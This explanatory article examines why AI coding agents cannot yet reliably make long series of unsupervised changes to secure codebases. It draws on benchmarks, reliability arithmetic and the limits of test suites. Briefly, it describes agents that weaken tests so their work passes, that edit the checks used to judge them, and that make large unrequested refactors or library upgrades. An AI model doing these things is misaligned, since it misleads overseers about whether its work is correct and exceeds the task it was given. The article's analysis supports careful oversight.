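# Why AI agents cannot yet reliably modify complex, secure codebases on their own

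## What does it mean for an AI agent to change a codebase safely?

A codebase is the source code, tests and configuration that together make up a software system. Large ones run to millions of lines, and people change them constantly to add features, fix bugs and close security holes. Since 2025, coding agents have done a growing share of that work. A coding agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that reads, edits and runs code over many steps with little human help. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a coding agent by its decisions about which information to obtain, what to change and how to assess the effect.

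AI agents can program, often very well, but nobody can yet let one make hundreds or thousands of changes to a large, security-critical codebase without human review and trust the result. The steps involved in making a single change show where the difficulty lies.

### One change, from request to release

Suppose a company runs a service for storing and sharing files, and customers want a button that downloads a whole folder at once. Somebody describes the request in a few sentences, which become the agent's task. The agent searches the codebase for the code that handles files and folders, reads it and edits it.

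A language model only takes in text and puts out text, and ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns its output into actions. The harness supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory of earlier work and permissions, such as which files it may edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness a "scaffold" and describes it as a controller that assembles what the model sees, selects actions and enforces constraints.

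After the edit, the agent runs the test suite, a collection of automatic checks. Each test runs some of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A test for the new button might create a folder with three files, download it, and count the files in the archive. The suite also includes earlier programmers' tests, which are there to catch regressions, meaning changes that break something that worked before. A passing test, as Zhou and colleagues put it, "checks only selected behavior", so if the old tests pass, they show only that the behaviour somebody thought to test has survived.

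The agent then submits its edits as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that waits for review. Traditionally, a second programmer reads it and either approves it or sends it back. AI now does some of this review. At the AI company Anthropic, an automated reviewer built on its own model, Claude, checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can be merged. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that this reviewer would have stopped about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service, before release. The company's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third would have been a real gain, but the other two thirds would still have been released.

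Once approved, the change is merged into the shared version that everyone else builds on. A release then makes that version available to customers and attackers.

The old code for downloading a single file first checks whether the user may read that file. The new folder code fetches files directly from storage without this check, so the archive can include a colleague's private documents. The button works and every old test passes, but the service no longer satisfies a security property, a statement about what a system must never allow, in this case one user reading another's files. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone violate such a property. The process would have caught it only if somebody had written a test with a private file in the folder, or if the reviewer had remembered a rule that appears nowhere in the edited lines.

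### What a solution would have to deliver

For an agent to work alone on a complex, secure codebase, each change has to add the requested behaviour, keep the old behaviour working, and leave the security properties intact. Someone must also have good grounds to believe all this without rereading the whole codebase.

Some of these requirements are much harder to check than others. New behaviour is the easiest, because pressing the button and opening the archive provides much of the evidence. Old behaviour is harder, because it covers everything else the system does, and much of that is not in any specification (the written statement of what software should and should not do). Customers may depend on a quirk that no programmer intended. Security properties are harder still, because they must hold for every possible input and user, including attackers, so even many successful downloads don't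 prove that a forbidden one is impossible.

The requirement people most easily overlook is having good grounds to trust the agent. Even if an agent never did damage, its owners could not leave it alone with a payment system unless they had some way to know that. They could have experts reread everything after each change, but the experts would then be doing most of the work the agent was supposed to save.

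### Three kinds of self-modification

An agent that works on a codebase for months ends up changing its own earlier work. Self-modification, in the broad sense, means an agent changing the software it maintains over time. The consequences of a mistake depend heavily on which software the agent is changing.

The codebase an agent changes is most often a product. For example, an agent might write a folder button in March without a permission check, then extend the button to shared folders in June. It is building on its own earlier code and may well repeat the omission. Still, the mistake stays inside the product, and the tests, the reviewers and the agent's own tools all work as before.

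An agent can also edit its own harness, and this already happens in ordinary commercial work. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI had written all of his code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). A fault in a harness affects more work than a fault in a product. If an edit garbles the agent's memory or loosens its permissions, the agent makes every later change to every project with the damaged harness.

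The remaining case is an agent that edits the tests or rules used to judge its work. A company cannot simply forbid this, because tests are part of the codebase and have to change when the intended behaviour changes. If the folder button should now leave out hidden files, the old test expects the wrong count and somebody must correct it. But an agent that is allowed to correct a test may also weaken one, by accident or because a weaker test is easier to pass. If the weakened test then misses a fault, it passes just as it would if the code were correct.

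Zhou and colleagues use a notation that distinguishes these cases. They write the agent as A = (S, H, θ), where S is assets such as memory and tools, H is the architecture, including the harness, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Running the agent on a task produces a piece of software, z. Maintaining a product changes z, editing the harness changes H, and retraining the model changes θ. Ren and colleagues describe retraining as slower and harder to reverse than changing the scaffold. In Zhou's scheme, a proposed new version of the agent replaces the old one only if it is accepted. An agent that edits its own checks changes the condition for acceptance, and that condition makes changes to the product and the harness tolerable. Research systems that rewrite their own harness to score better on benchmarks depend on it entirely.

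### Why "reliable" is a demanding word

Let p be the probability that a single change does damage that nobody notices at the time. If the changes are independent, the probability that none of n changes does such damage is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Unnoticed damage per change (p) | 100 changes all clean | 1,000 changes all clean | 10,000 changes all clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically never |
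| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that gets 99 of every 100 changes right would be a good colleague, but it has only a 37% chance of making a hundred unsupervised changes without damaging the codebase. Over a thousand changes, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. For a 90% chance over a thousand changes, the probability p that each change does damage must satisfy (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.9, so p must be about 1 in 10,000.

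A thousand changes is a realistic number. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that together cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. If p had been 1% (an illustrative assumption, not a measurement of that project), about eight of those fixes would have done hidden damage, and the chance that none did would have been about 1 in 3,000.

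The value of p depends on both the agent and its checks. If an agent damages something in 2% of its changes and its checks catch half of the damage, p is 1%. Either the agent or the checks can improve, but lowering p from 1% to 1 in 10,000 through better checks alone would require catching 99 of every 100 faults that the current checks miss.

The independence assumption is false. Once the folder button ignores permissions, later features that call the same code ignore them too, so p rises as the series goes on. Faults also cluster. If an agent misunderstands one codebase in a hundred, ruins every change there and makes no mistakes anywhere else, its average p is 1%, but 99 owners see no faults and one sees every change ruined. The formula also leaves out repair, since a later change may happen to fix an earlier fault, and severity, since it counts a crooked icon the same as a leaked medical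 file.

Part of this result holds even if faults are not independent. The chance of at least one fault in n changes is at most n times the average p, so a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 guarantees at least a 90% chance of making a thousand changes without a fault. Independence affects whether a higher fault rate would also be enough.

To show with 95% confidence that an agent's p is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 changes in a row without a fault, under the same independence assumption. Somebody would also have to examine each change closely enough to find damage that the normal process misses.

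### How capable agents are now

The best-known measure of agents' abilities is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the fitted chance of success is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage; the agent usually finishes much faster than the person.

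In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

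The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their lengths. In January 2026, METR (2026) put its error bars at roughly a factor of two in each direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

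We can infer little about p from a horizon of 27 hours, though. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, each starts afresh, and an automatic check determines success. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so its measure doesn't capture how the first change affects the nine-hundredth. The headline figure is also for a 50% success rate. METR publishes an 80% horizon as well but not a 99% one, because measuring it would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It does expect horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend. METR's tasks weren't designed to show whether unnoticed damage halves every time the horizon doubles, but if it did, going from 1% to 1 in 10,000 would take between six and seven doublings, or about two years at the present pace.

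Agents do worse where no automatic check exists. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation requires deciding what would count as good evidence, which is close to what the owner of a codebase needs.

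Internal data from AI labs also show that agents often fail or need human help on long or complex tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how its researchers use agents, found that success rates rose across several levels of difficulty between January and July, but that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that by November agents were completing 46% of multi-hour research tasks without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failing 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and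 41 times longer than Google's. Part of that gap may come from the tasks rather than the agents, because real workloads contain vague requests and some impossible ones, but an unsupervised agent would face those requests too.

None of this has slowed adoption. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put his company's share at roughly 80%. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) reports that figure along with a warning that the evidence on productivity is much more contested. These percentages also depend on what is counted. When Anthropic's chief executive said AI was writing 90% of the company's code, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that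 this was true for a minority of teams and that the company-wide average for merged lines was closer to 50%.

The share of merged code written by an AI also doesn't show who was responsible for that code. Anthropic says its engineers still direct and review the work. But the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but somebody still has to check all of that code, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read as fast as Claude writes.

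## How often do agents break working software over a long series of changes?

Most coding benchmarks reset the codebase after every task, so they don't measure how often agents break software over a long series of changes. In SWE-bench, the best known of them, an agent gets a bug report or feature request from a real project on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with the codebase as it stood at the time. The agent edits the code, and the project's tests determine whether the change passes. The next task starts from code that people wrote, without the agent's edits, so a fix that would cause trouble later scores the same as one that wouldn't.

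A project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, are harder to satisfy than its tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed patches by models up to GPT-5 and would have rejected many that passed the tests. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports later scores on a benchmark that also grades design. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of the tasks when graded on behaviour alone and 15.9% when graded on design quality as well. Claude Fable 5 scored lower on behaviour alone (46.5%) but higher when design counted too (29.1%).

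Design matters because people keep changing the software they use. In 1980 the computer scientist Meir Lehman set out his laws of software evolution. According to the summary in *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a program's complexity grows and its quality declines as it is maintained. Lehman allowed that complexity need not grow if somebody works to reduce it. The laws describe software written by people, so some decline is normal even without agents. The open questions about agents are how fast quality declines when they maintain software and whether they do the work that slows the decline.

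### Counting regressions: SWE-CI

Chen and colleagues built their benchmark, released in March 2026, to measure how often agents break working software over a long series of changes. The CI in its name stands for continuous integration, the practice of merging small changes often and running the tests on each. The team searched GitHub for Python projects with a test suite and at least three years of active maintenance, and took 100 pairs of snapshots from 68 of them. Each pair has an earlier and a later version, separated on average by 233 days and 71 commits (saved sets of changes). The agent starts from the earlier version and tries to make it pass the later version's tests.

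Two copies of the same model usually share the job. The "architect" studies the failing tests and the code, then writes up to five requirements describing the desired behaviour, not how to code it. The "programmer" edits the code to meet them. Neither is allowed to run the tests, so an outside system runs them after each round, and the architect uses the results to write the next requirements. The loop runs for up to 20 rounds on the same code, so shortcuts taken in early rounds remain in later ones.

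To score a version c of the code, Chen and colleagues count the tests it passes, n(c). With c₀ as the starting version and c* as the target, the normalized change is

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / (n(c*) − n(c₀)) if n(c) ≥ n(c₀),

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / n(c₀) otherwise.

Suppose the starting version passes 80 tests and the target passes 100. An agent whose code passes 90 scores 0.5, and one whose code passes only 60 scores −0.25. A score of 1 means the agent's code passes as many tests as the target, and −1 means the agent broke every test that used to pass.

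EvoScore combines the N rounds into one number, a weighted average:

e = Σ γⁱ a(cᵢ) / Σ γⁱ, with i running from 1 to N and γ ≥ 1.

If γ is 1, all rounds count equally. A larger γ gives later rounds more weight, which favours agents whose code holds up later. For example, an agent that scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 over three rounds has the same average, 0.5, as one that scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. With γ = 2, the first agent gets about 0.46 and the second about 0.54.

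EvoScore can hide regressions, because a round that repairs ten tests and breaks five looks like a gain of five. Chen and colleagues also report a zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which no passing test broke at any point. The rate was below 0.25 for most of the 20 models they tried, and only two Claude Opus models exceeded 0.5.

A model's zero-regression rate, the share of tasks it gets through without a regression, can be converted into a rough chance of breaking something in each round, assuming that all 20 rounds run and are independent. A zero-regression rate of 0.25 gives a chance q of about 6.7% per round, since (1 − q)²⁰ = 0.25, and a rate of 0.5 gives about 3.4%. On these assumptions, most models were above 6.7% and the two Opus models were below 3.4%. The real rates per round were probably higher, because stronger models often finished early. If a task takes only ten rounds,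 a zero-regression rate of 0.5 implies 6.7% per round.

The ban on running tests has the opposite effect, because an agent in ordinary use would run them and repair some of the damage before submitting its changes. SWE-CI also can't give us a value for p in the earlier calculation, because it counts regressions that a test detected, while p counts damage that nobody notices. It does show how often agents in early 2026 needed something to catch their regressions.

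Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' code with human programmers' code on tasks the agents solved. On Pylint, a tool that checks conventions such as line length and naming, 15 of the 20 models scored better than the humans. On the maintainability index, which reflects how complicated the code is, all 20 scored worse. The agents changed fewer lines than the humans. The researchers think people use the extra lines for structure that makes later changes easier, though some of those lines may do work that the tests don't check.

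### From isolated tasks to a sequence: SWE-Milestone

SWE-CI doesn't show how the same agent would have done on the same work with clean code. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first called *EvoClaw*, makes that comparison.

The benchmark is meant to use realistic units of work, which a project's history doesn't supply directly. Some commits correct a typo while others add a major feature, and their order doesn't show which ones depend on which. Software called DeepCommit uses AI agents to group commits into milestones. It picks out commits that began a new line of development, gathers the later commits that belong with each, and works out which milestones depend on others. Then it rebuilds the code milestone by milestone and checks that the code compiles and the tests run. If two commits conflict in the new order, DeepCommit usually adds a missing dependency.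 An agent writes a specification for each milestone from the original code, and human experts check that it contains enough to solve the task. The benchmark has 98 milestones from seven projects in five programming languages.

Deng and colleagues ran the same milestones in two settings. In the isolated setting, the agent starts each milestone from the project's own code. In the continuous setting, it builds on the code it has produced so far. Frontier models scored over 80% in the isolated setting, but the best score in the continuous setting was 38.0%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Since the tasks were the same, the drop must come from working in sequence on code the agent had already changed.

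An agent can score close to 38% even if the software still passes 99% of the tests it passed before, though breaking 1% would be far too much for a payment system. Each milestone has new tests, which should start to pass, and old tests, which should keep passing. Recall is the share of new tests that the agent gets to pass. Precision is (F + 1) / (F + B + 1), where F is the number of tests fixed and B the number broken. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R). An average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. If an agent gets all 17 new tests to pass and breaks 62 old ones, or 1%, its recall is 1, its precision is 18/80, or 0.225, and its score is about 37%.

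The share of milestones that agents completed with every test passing was lower, at most 13.4% (Gemini 3 Pro), and most of those milestones came early in the sequence. *EvoClaw*'s summary for lay readers mistakenly gives this as 13% of projects rather than milestones.

Recall grew almost linearly through the sequence, while precision levelled off for every model. The agents could still add features late in a project, but they broke old ones faster than they repaired them. To see how the damage spread, Deng and colleagues followed each test that Claude Opus 4.6 broke until the agent repaired it or the run ended. Late in the runs, failures inherited from earlier milestones made up a growing share of the total, and some faults prevented later tests from running. About 57% of the breakages came from logic errors, where the agent changed the right thing but got the code wrong. The rest came from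 missing pieces and unnecessary changes. Another Claude model assigned these causes, so the shares are approximate.

### The models of autumn 2026

The scores above are for models from spring 2026 or earlier. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine newer models in November. Its benchmark has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps on one codebase, and each step is a substantial job with a time limit of two to four hours. In one task, the agent builds an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then upgrades it release by release to version 5.5. Most steps also include retests of what the agent built in earlier steps.

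Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the steps and completed 18.5% of the chains, while GPT-6 Astra passed 36.7% and completed 6.9%. On 38 of the 69 tasks, no model succeeded in any of its four attempts.

Failures clustered heavily. If Opus 5.5 had the same 56.8% chance of passing every step, whatever happened earlier, it would finish an eight-step chain about 1% of the time, far less often than it actually did. Across all the models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of steps that followed a failure. Part of this gap arises because an unrepaired fault makes the agent fail the retest at the next step. Part of it must come from some tasks being harder than others. Zeng and colleagues did not run the later steps from correct code, as Deng and colleagues had done, so it is unknown how much of the difficulty these newer models created for themselves.

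### Why damage accumulates

Early design choices are one cause. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents built programs from scratch and extended them over several checkpoints without knowing what would come next. One program, a code search tool, had to handle only Python at first, then JavaScript and C++ as well, and by the fifth checkpoint Go, Rust and Java too. An agent that had written its Python rules directly into the search function had to either rewrite that function or keep adding special cases to it. In one solution, the function grew to 117 lines this way.

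Orlanski and colleagues measured "structural erosion", the share of a program's complexity in functions with more than ten independent paths. It rose in 77% of runs. The agents' code was twice as eroded as that of 473 open-source Python projects, and 2.3 times as verbose. The human projects declined too, as Lehman's laws predict, but less often and by less. Prompting the agents to write cleaner code improved their initial code but did not slow its decline.

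It is less clear whether this complexity causes the next change to fail. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, gave agents the same follow-up task on two versions of a codebase that differed in whether humans or an agent had written one part. Both versions passed the same existing tests. The four models, which included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, usually did worse on the agent's version. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark of professional codebases, though GPT-5 did slightly better with agent code on the same benchmark.

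When an agent's follow-up change worked on only one of the two versions, differences in how the versions checked inputs or handled errors predicted which one, but the complexity of the inherited code did not. If the agent's version differed in this way, the odds that the follow-up worked only on the human version were 1.83 times as high. For example, the human code might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's code continues with an empty value. However, an AI judge directly attributed only about a fifth of the failures it examined to such a difference, and complexity may matter more in series longer than two steps.

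Lost context makes inherited code harder to work with. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the harness summarises or deletes older material. In SlopCodeBench, the agent starts each checkpoint with no record of the earlier conversation, so it can recover the reasons for a design only from the code. In Deng and colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 4.6 did much more reading and searching just after its harness had compressed its history, apparently to relearn the code. Models that explored more tended to score higher than others in the same harness. An agent with no record of why the code was written a certain way can also mistake an old bug for a deliberate choice. In one of Zeng and colleagues' runs, the program gave an invalid number where the documentation called for a zero. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed the discrepancy but kept the invalid number because the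 inherited code produced it.

The work also gets harder as it goes on. In SWE-CI, the models made their largest gains in the first one to four rounds, which left the difficult requirements for later. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models then resort to trial and error, which would cause more frequent but smaller regressions. Their data only weakly support this, since regressions became more frequent for 12 of the 20 models and smaller for 11. Deng and colleagues found more direct signs of trial and error. Milestones near the end of a sequence took much more effort than the same milestones did in isolation, and the agents that scored worst edited the same files repeatedly while rarely running tests.

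Agents sometimes add risk by changing things nobody asked them to change. In an extreme case described in *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent asked to delete three lines of unused code changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. In 3,691 patches to Java projects, from models no newer than early 2025, agents mixed in unrequested refactoring (restructuring code without altering what it does) 21.4% of the time, compared with 36.7% for human programmers. This refactoring was associated with compilation failures, which show up at once, but had no significant link to whether a patch solved the problem.

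Zeng and colleagues describe a less obvious example. GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library called Guice without being asked, and the application then handled two web requests differently. In another run, an agent made the same upgrade, compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade.

Forbidding all refactoring would not help, because refactoring is the work that Lehman thought could hold complexity down. But agents often fail at it even when it is the whole task. *SWE-Bench ProMax*, a benchmark from August 2026, contains 170 large refactoring tasks in seven programming languages, each requiring changes to 11 files on average. The best model solved 41.2%.

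### Evidence that agents are getting better

In SWE-CI, each company's newer models always beat its older ones, and models released in 2026 brought the largest gains. Deng and colleagues found large improvements too, with each model running in its maker's own harness:

| Older and newer model | SWE-Milestone score | Milestones fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | 15.2% → 29.6% | 5.5% → 5.9% |
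| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | 25.9% → 36.3% | 6.3% → 11.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex → GPT-5.3-Codex | 13.5% → 28.9% | 4.8% → 9.6% |

Partial progress and complete success don't always improve together. Sonnet's score nearly doubled, but it finished hardly any more milestones.

SlopCodeBench shows much less progress since then. On the leaderboard at Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, which includes models from autumn 2026, GPT-5.5 passed 14.8% of checkpoints with all earlier tests still passing. GPT-6 Astra reached 16.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 14.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 13.3%. Astra passed only three more of the 196 checkpoints than GPT-5.5, and its code was half as verbose but slightly more eroded. The scoring is strict because the agents never see the tests and one missed detail at the start can fail every later checkpoint. Scores may have stagnated partly because newer models are no better at guessing such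 details.

*Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) provides the best evidence that agents can sustain a long project. It describes EvoX Genesis, a system designed to address the problem of lost context. Genesis divides a project among many short-lived agents, each of which works on its own copy of the code and is responsible for one folder. A supervising agent reviews the result and merges it only if it passes the checks. The working agent's conversation then disappears, but the code, the tests and written notes on what each folder must do remain for the next agent.

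Genesis used DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, to build a compiler for the C programming language from an empty codebase, producing nearly 220,000 lines of Rust code. The work took 1,019 agent episodes over 123 hours and cost about $44 in model fees. Huang and colleagues tested the compiler on a fixed set of 100 randomly generated programs. It handled 61 correctly at first and 93 after repairs. The other seven timed out even with Clang, an established compiler. All 93 still worked after a further revision.

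So a series of a thousand changes doesn't have to end in collapse, even with a model whose slightly later version completed only 6.5% of Zeng and colleagues' chains. But Huang and colleagues ran the project once, and people set its goals, chose the outside tests and started its second phase. We also can't tell from three checks on 100 programs how many of the thousand episodes broke something along the way.

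Another Genesis project was a renderer, a program that draws 3D graphics, for the web standard WebGL. Between two versions, it began passing 39 pages of the WebGL 2 test suite and began failing five that it had passed before. After later repairs, it passed 2,017 of the 2,019 pages across both WebGL suites. The agents could find and fix the five regressions because a thorough public test suite already existed. The company with the file-sharing service has only the tests that its own programmers and agents thought to write.

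## Why is a passing test suite weak evidence that a change is safe?

A test suite can reach 100% line and branch coverage and still miss a serious bug, even in a six-line function. Programmers often judge how thorough a suite is by its coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. Full line coverage means that every line runs. Full branch coverage also requires the tests to take both paths wherever the code can go one of two ways.

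Suppose that on the file-sharing service, the owner of a file can always download it. Other people can download it only if the owner has switched sharing on and has put them on the file's list of readers. An agent writes this function in Python:

```python
def may_download(user, file):
    if user == file.owner:
        return True
    if file.sharing_on or user in file.readers:
        return True
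    return False
```

The `or` should be an `and`. As it stands, once Alice switches sharing on for a file, anybody can download it, whether or not they are on her list. The agent also writes three tests:

1. Alice asks for her own file, which has sharing off and an empty list. The expected answer is yes.
2. Bob asks for a file of Alice's that has sharing on and Bob on the list. The expected answer is yes.
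3. Bob asks for a file of Alice's that has sharing off and an empty list. The expected answer is no.

All three tests pass. Together they run every line, and each `if` is true in one test and false in another, so coverage is complete. But the two conditions in the second `if` are both true in test 2 and both false in test 3, so `or` and `and` give the same result in both tests.

### Planting faults to test the tests

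Mutation testing can expose this gap. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small planted fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The faulty copies are called mutants, and the suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails on it. The mutation score is the number of mutants killed divided by the number made. Six mutants of the function give these results:

| Planted change | Tests that fail |
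|---|---|
| `==` becomes `!=` | 1 and 3 |
| First `return True` becomes `return False` | 1 |
| `or` becomes `and` | none |
| `in` becomes `not in` | 3 |
| Second `return True` becomes `return False` | 2 |
| `return False` becomes `return True` | 3 |

The suite kills five of the six mutants, for a mutation score of 83%. The surviving mutant is the correct version of the function. Killing it requires a test in which `or` and `and` give different answers, such as one where Bob, who is not on the list, asks for a file with sharing on.

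The programmer then has to decide which answer the new test should expect. Under the company's rule the right answer is no, and a test that expects no fails on the agent's code and exposes the bug. But a programmer who copies the code's output will write a test that expects yes. That test passes and kills the last mutant. The mutation score rises to 100% with the bug still there, and the suite will now fail if anybody fixes it.

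### Where the expected answers come from

A test oracle is whatever determines whether a program's output is correct. Reliable oracles are often missing or take a lot of work to build, which is known as the oracle problem. A wrong answer is harder to recognise as a failure than a crash, because it looks like any other answer. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies and found that functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing, were among the most frequently reported.

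When a language model writes tests, its main evidence of what the code should do is often the code itself. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) give an example from Apache Commons Lang, a Java library, in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* One of the library's functions should return true if two pieces of text contain the same characters, even if the program stores them as different types. An old version returned false when the types differed. A model given the corrected function wrote a test that expected true, but the same model, given the buggy function and the same instructions, wrote a test that expected false.

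A model told to write tests that pass is more likely to write tests that accept existing bugs, because a test that exposed a bug would fail. Models can sometimes infer what the programmer intended from names or comments, and documentation helps. But Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which tests written from buggy code exposed the bug much less often than tests written from the corrected code.

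Tests that record what the code does now are still useful for catching later regressions, but if the code is wrong, they will fail when someone fixes it. For example, a test based on the finished folder button could expect the archive to include a colleague's private documents. An agent that later added the missing permission check would see that test fail and might conclude that the check was wrong.

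### Do high scores predict that tests will find real bugs?

Research on tests written by people gave reasons to doubt passing test suites well before language models. In 2014, Inozemtseva and Holmes found that much of the link between a suite's coverage and its ability to detect mutants (copies of a program with small, deliberate faults) disappeared once they compared suites of the same size. In 2018, Papadakis and colleagues found that the link between a suite's mutation score, the share of mutants it detects, and its ability to detect real bugs also weakened once they accounted for suite size.

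Zhao and colleagues repeated both studies with tests written by 11 models, mostly from 2025. They took 318 Java functions with known bugs from 17 open-source projects and used a buggy and a corrected version of each function. The models wrote 101,123 tests, some from the buggy versions and some from the corrected ones. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the buggy one.

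For tests written from correct code, branch coverage and mutation score were both good for ranking models by how many bugs their tests detected. Average branch coverage had a correlation of 0.86 with bug detection, as did mutation score, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. These figures rest on only 13 data points, and two models are counted twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without.

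Among suites written by the same model, the correlations were weak, typically below 0.2 for coverage. This comparison matters more to the owner of a codebase, who has usually already chosen a model and wants to know whether a particular suite is any good. The number of tests in a suite also had little relation to how many bugs it found.

For tests written from buggy code, coverage was a poor guide even for ranking models. Mutation scores could not be used at all, because mutation testing requires a suite that passes. Anyone using it would first have to remove the failing tests, including those that had found the bug.

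An agent's new code belongs in this second group until somebody has shown that it is correct. High coverage of that code is weak evidence that the tests would expose a bug in it. Stricter coverage measures can help testers choose inputs. The aviation standard DO-178B, which Zhao and colleagues mention, requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome by itself. That rule would have required a test of `may_download` with sharing on and Bob off the list, but somebody would still have had to specify the correct result.

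### When the code changes and the tests must follow

Tests also need updating as the code changes. Most research examines how well models write isolated tests. *TAM-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for maintaining whole test suites, describes such maintenance as underexplored.

Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, tested one part of this problem with eight models and 22,374 variants of small Java and Python programs. For each model, they collected programs that passed all the tests the model had written for them. Then they edited one line to change what the program did, for example by making a loop stop one step early. A fresh session of the model received the edited program, without the original, and had to write thorough, passing tests for it.

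On average, only 66.5% of the new tests passed, and branch coverage fell from 76.1% to 60.6%. Of the 23,977 tests that failed, 99% ran the edited line and would have passed on the original program. One program counted the different strings in its input, and the edit made it ignore the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and 10 as the expected answer, but the edited program printed 9.

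This looks like the opposite of the Commons Lang case, where the model accepted a bug as correct, but in both cases the model had no specification and had to guess whether odd code was a mistake or a requirement. If the edit to the string counter had been an accident, the failing test would have correctly caught a bug. Mutation testing introduces this kind of fault on purpose and counts it as caught, or "killed", when a test fails. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (Leith, 2026) suggests the models may also have remembered the original programs, which come from a public collection.

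Haroon and colleagues also made edits that left the program's behaviour unchanged, such as renaming a variable or adding an empty `else`. The average pass rate still fell, to 78.9%. The edits may not have caused all of that drop. The researchers had kept only programs for which a model's first set of tests was perfect, and a model's output varies between attempts, so a second set of tests for the unchanged program might also have done worse. They did not run that comparison. The 99% figure is more reliable, because a careless test would usually have failed on the original program too.

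After edits that changed behaviour, GPT-5 Mini's tests passed 82.9% of the time, while those of Nemotron-3-Nano, a much smaller model, passed 40.7%.

### Newer models write tests about as well as people do

Leith's own results, from August 2026, are much more favourable. He compared Claude's tests with those of two established Python projects, the web framework Django and the data-analysis library Pandas, whose tests are almost all written by people. Claude's tests came from Extractor, a tool of about 21,000 lines that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written for Leith over several weeks. Leith had never published the code, so Claude could not have seen it in training. In 78% of the episodes in which Claude wrote or edited tests, nobody had directly asked it to.

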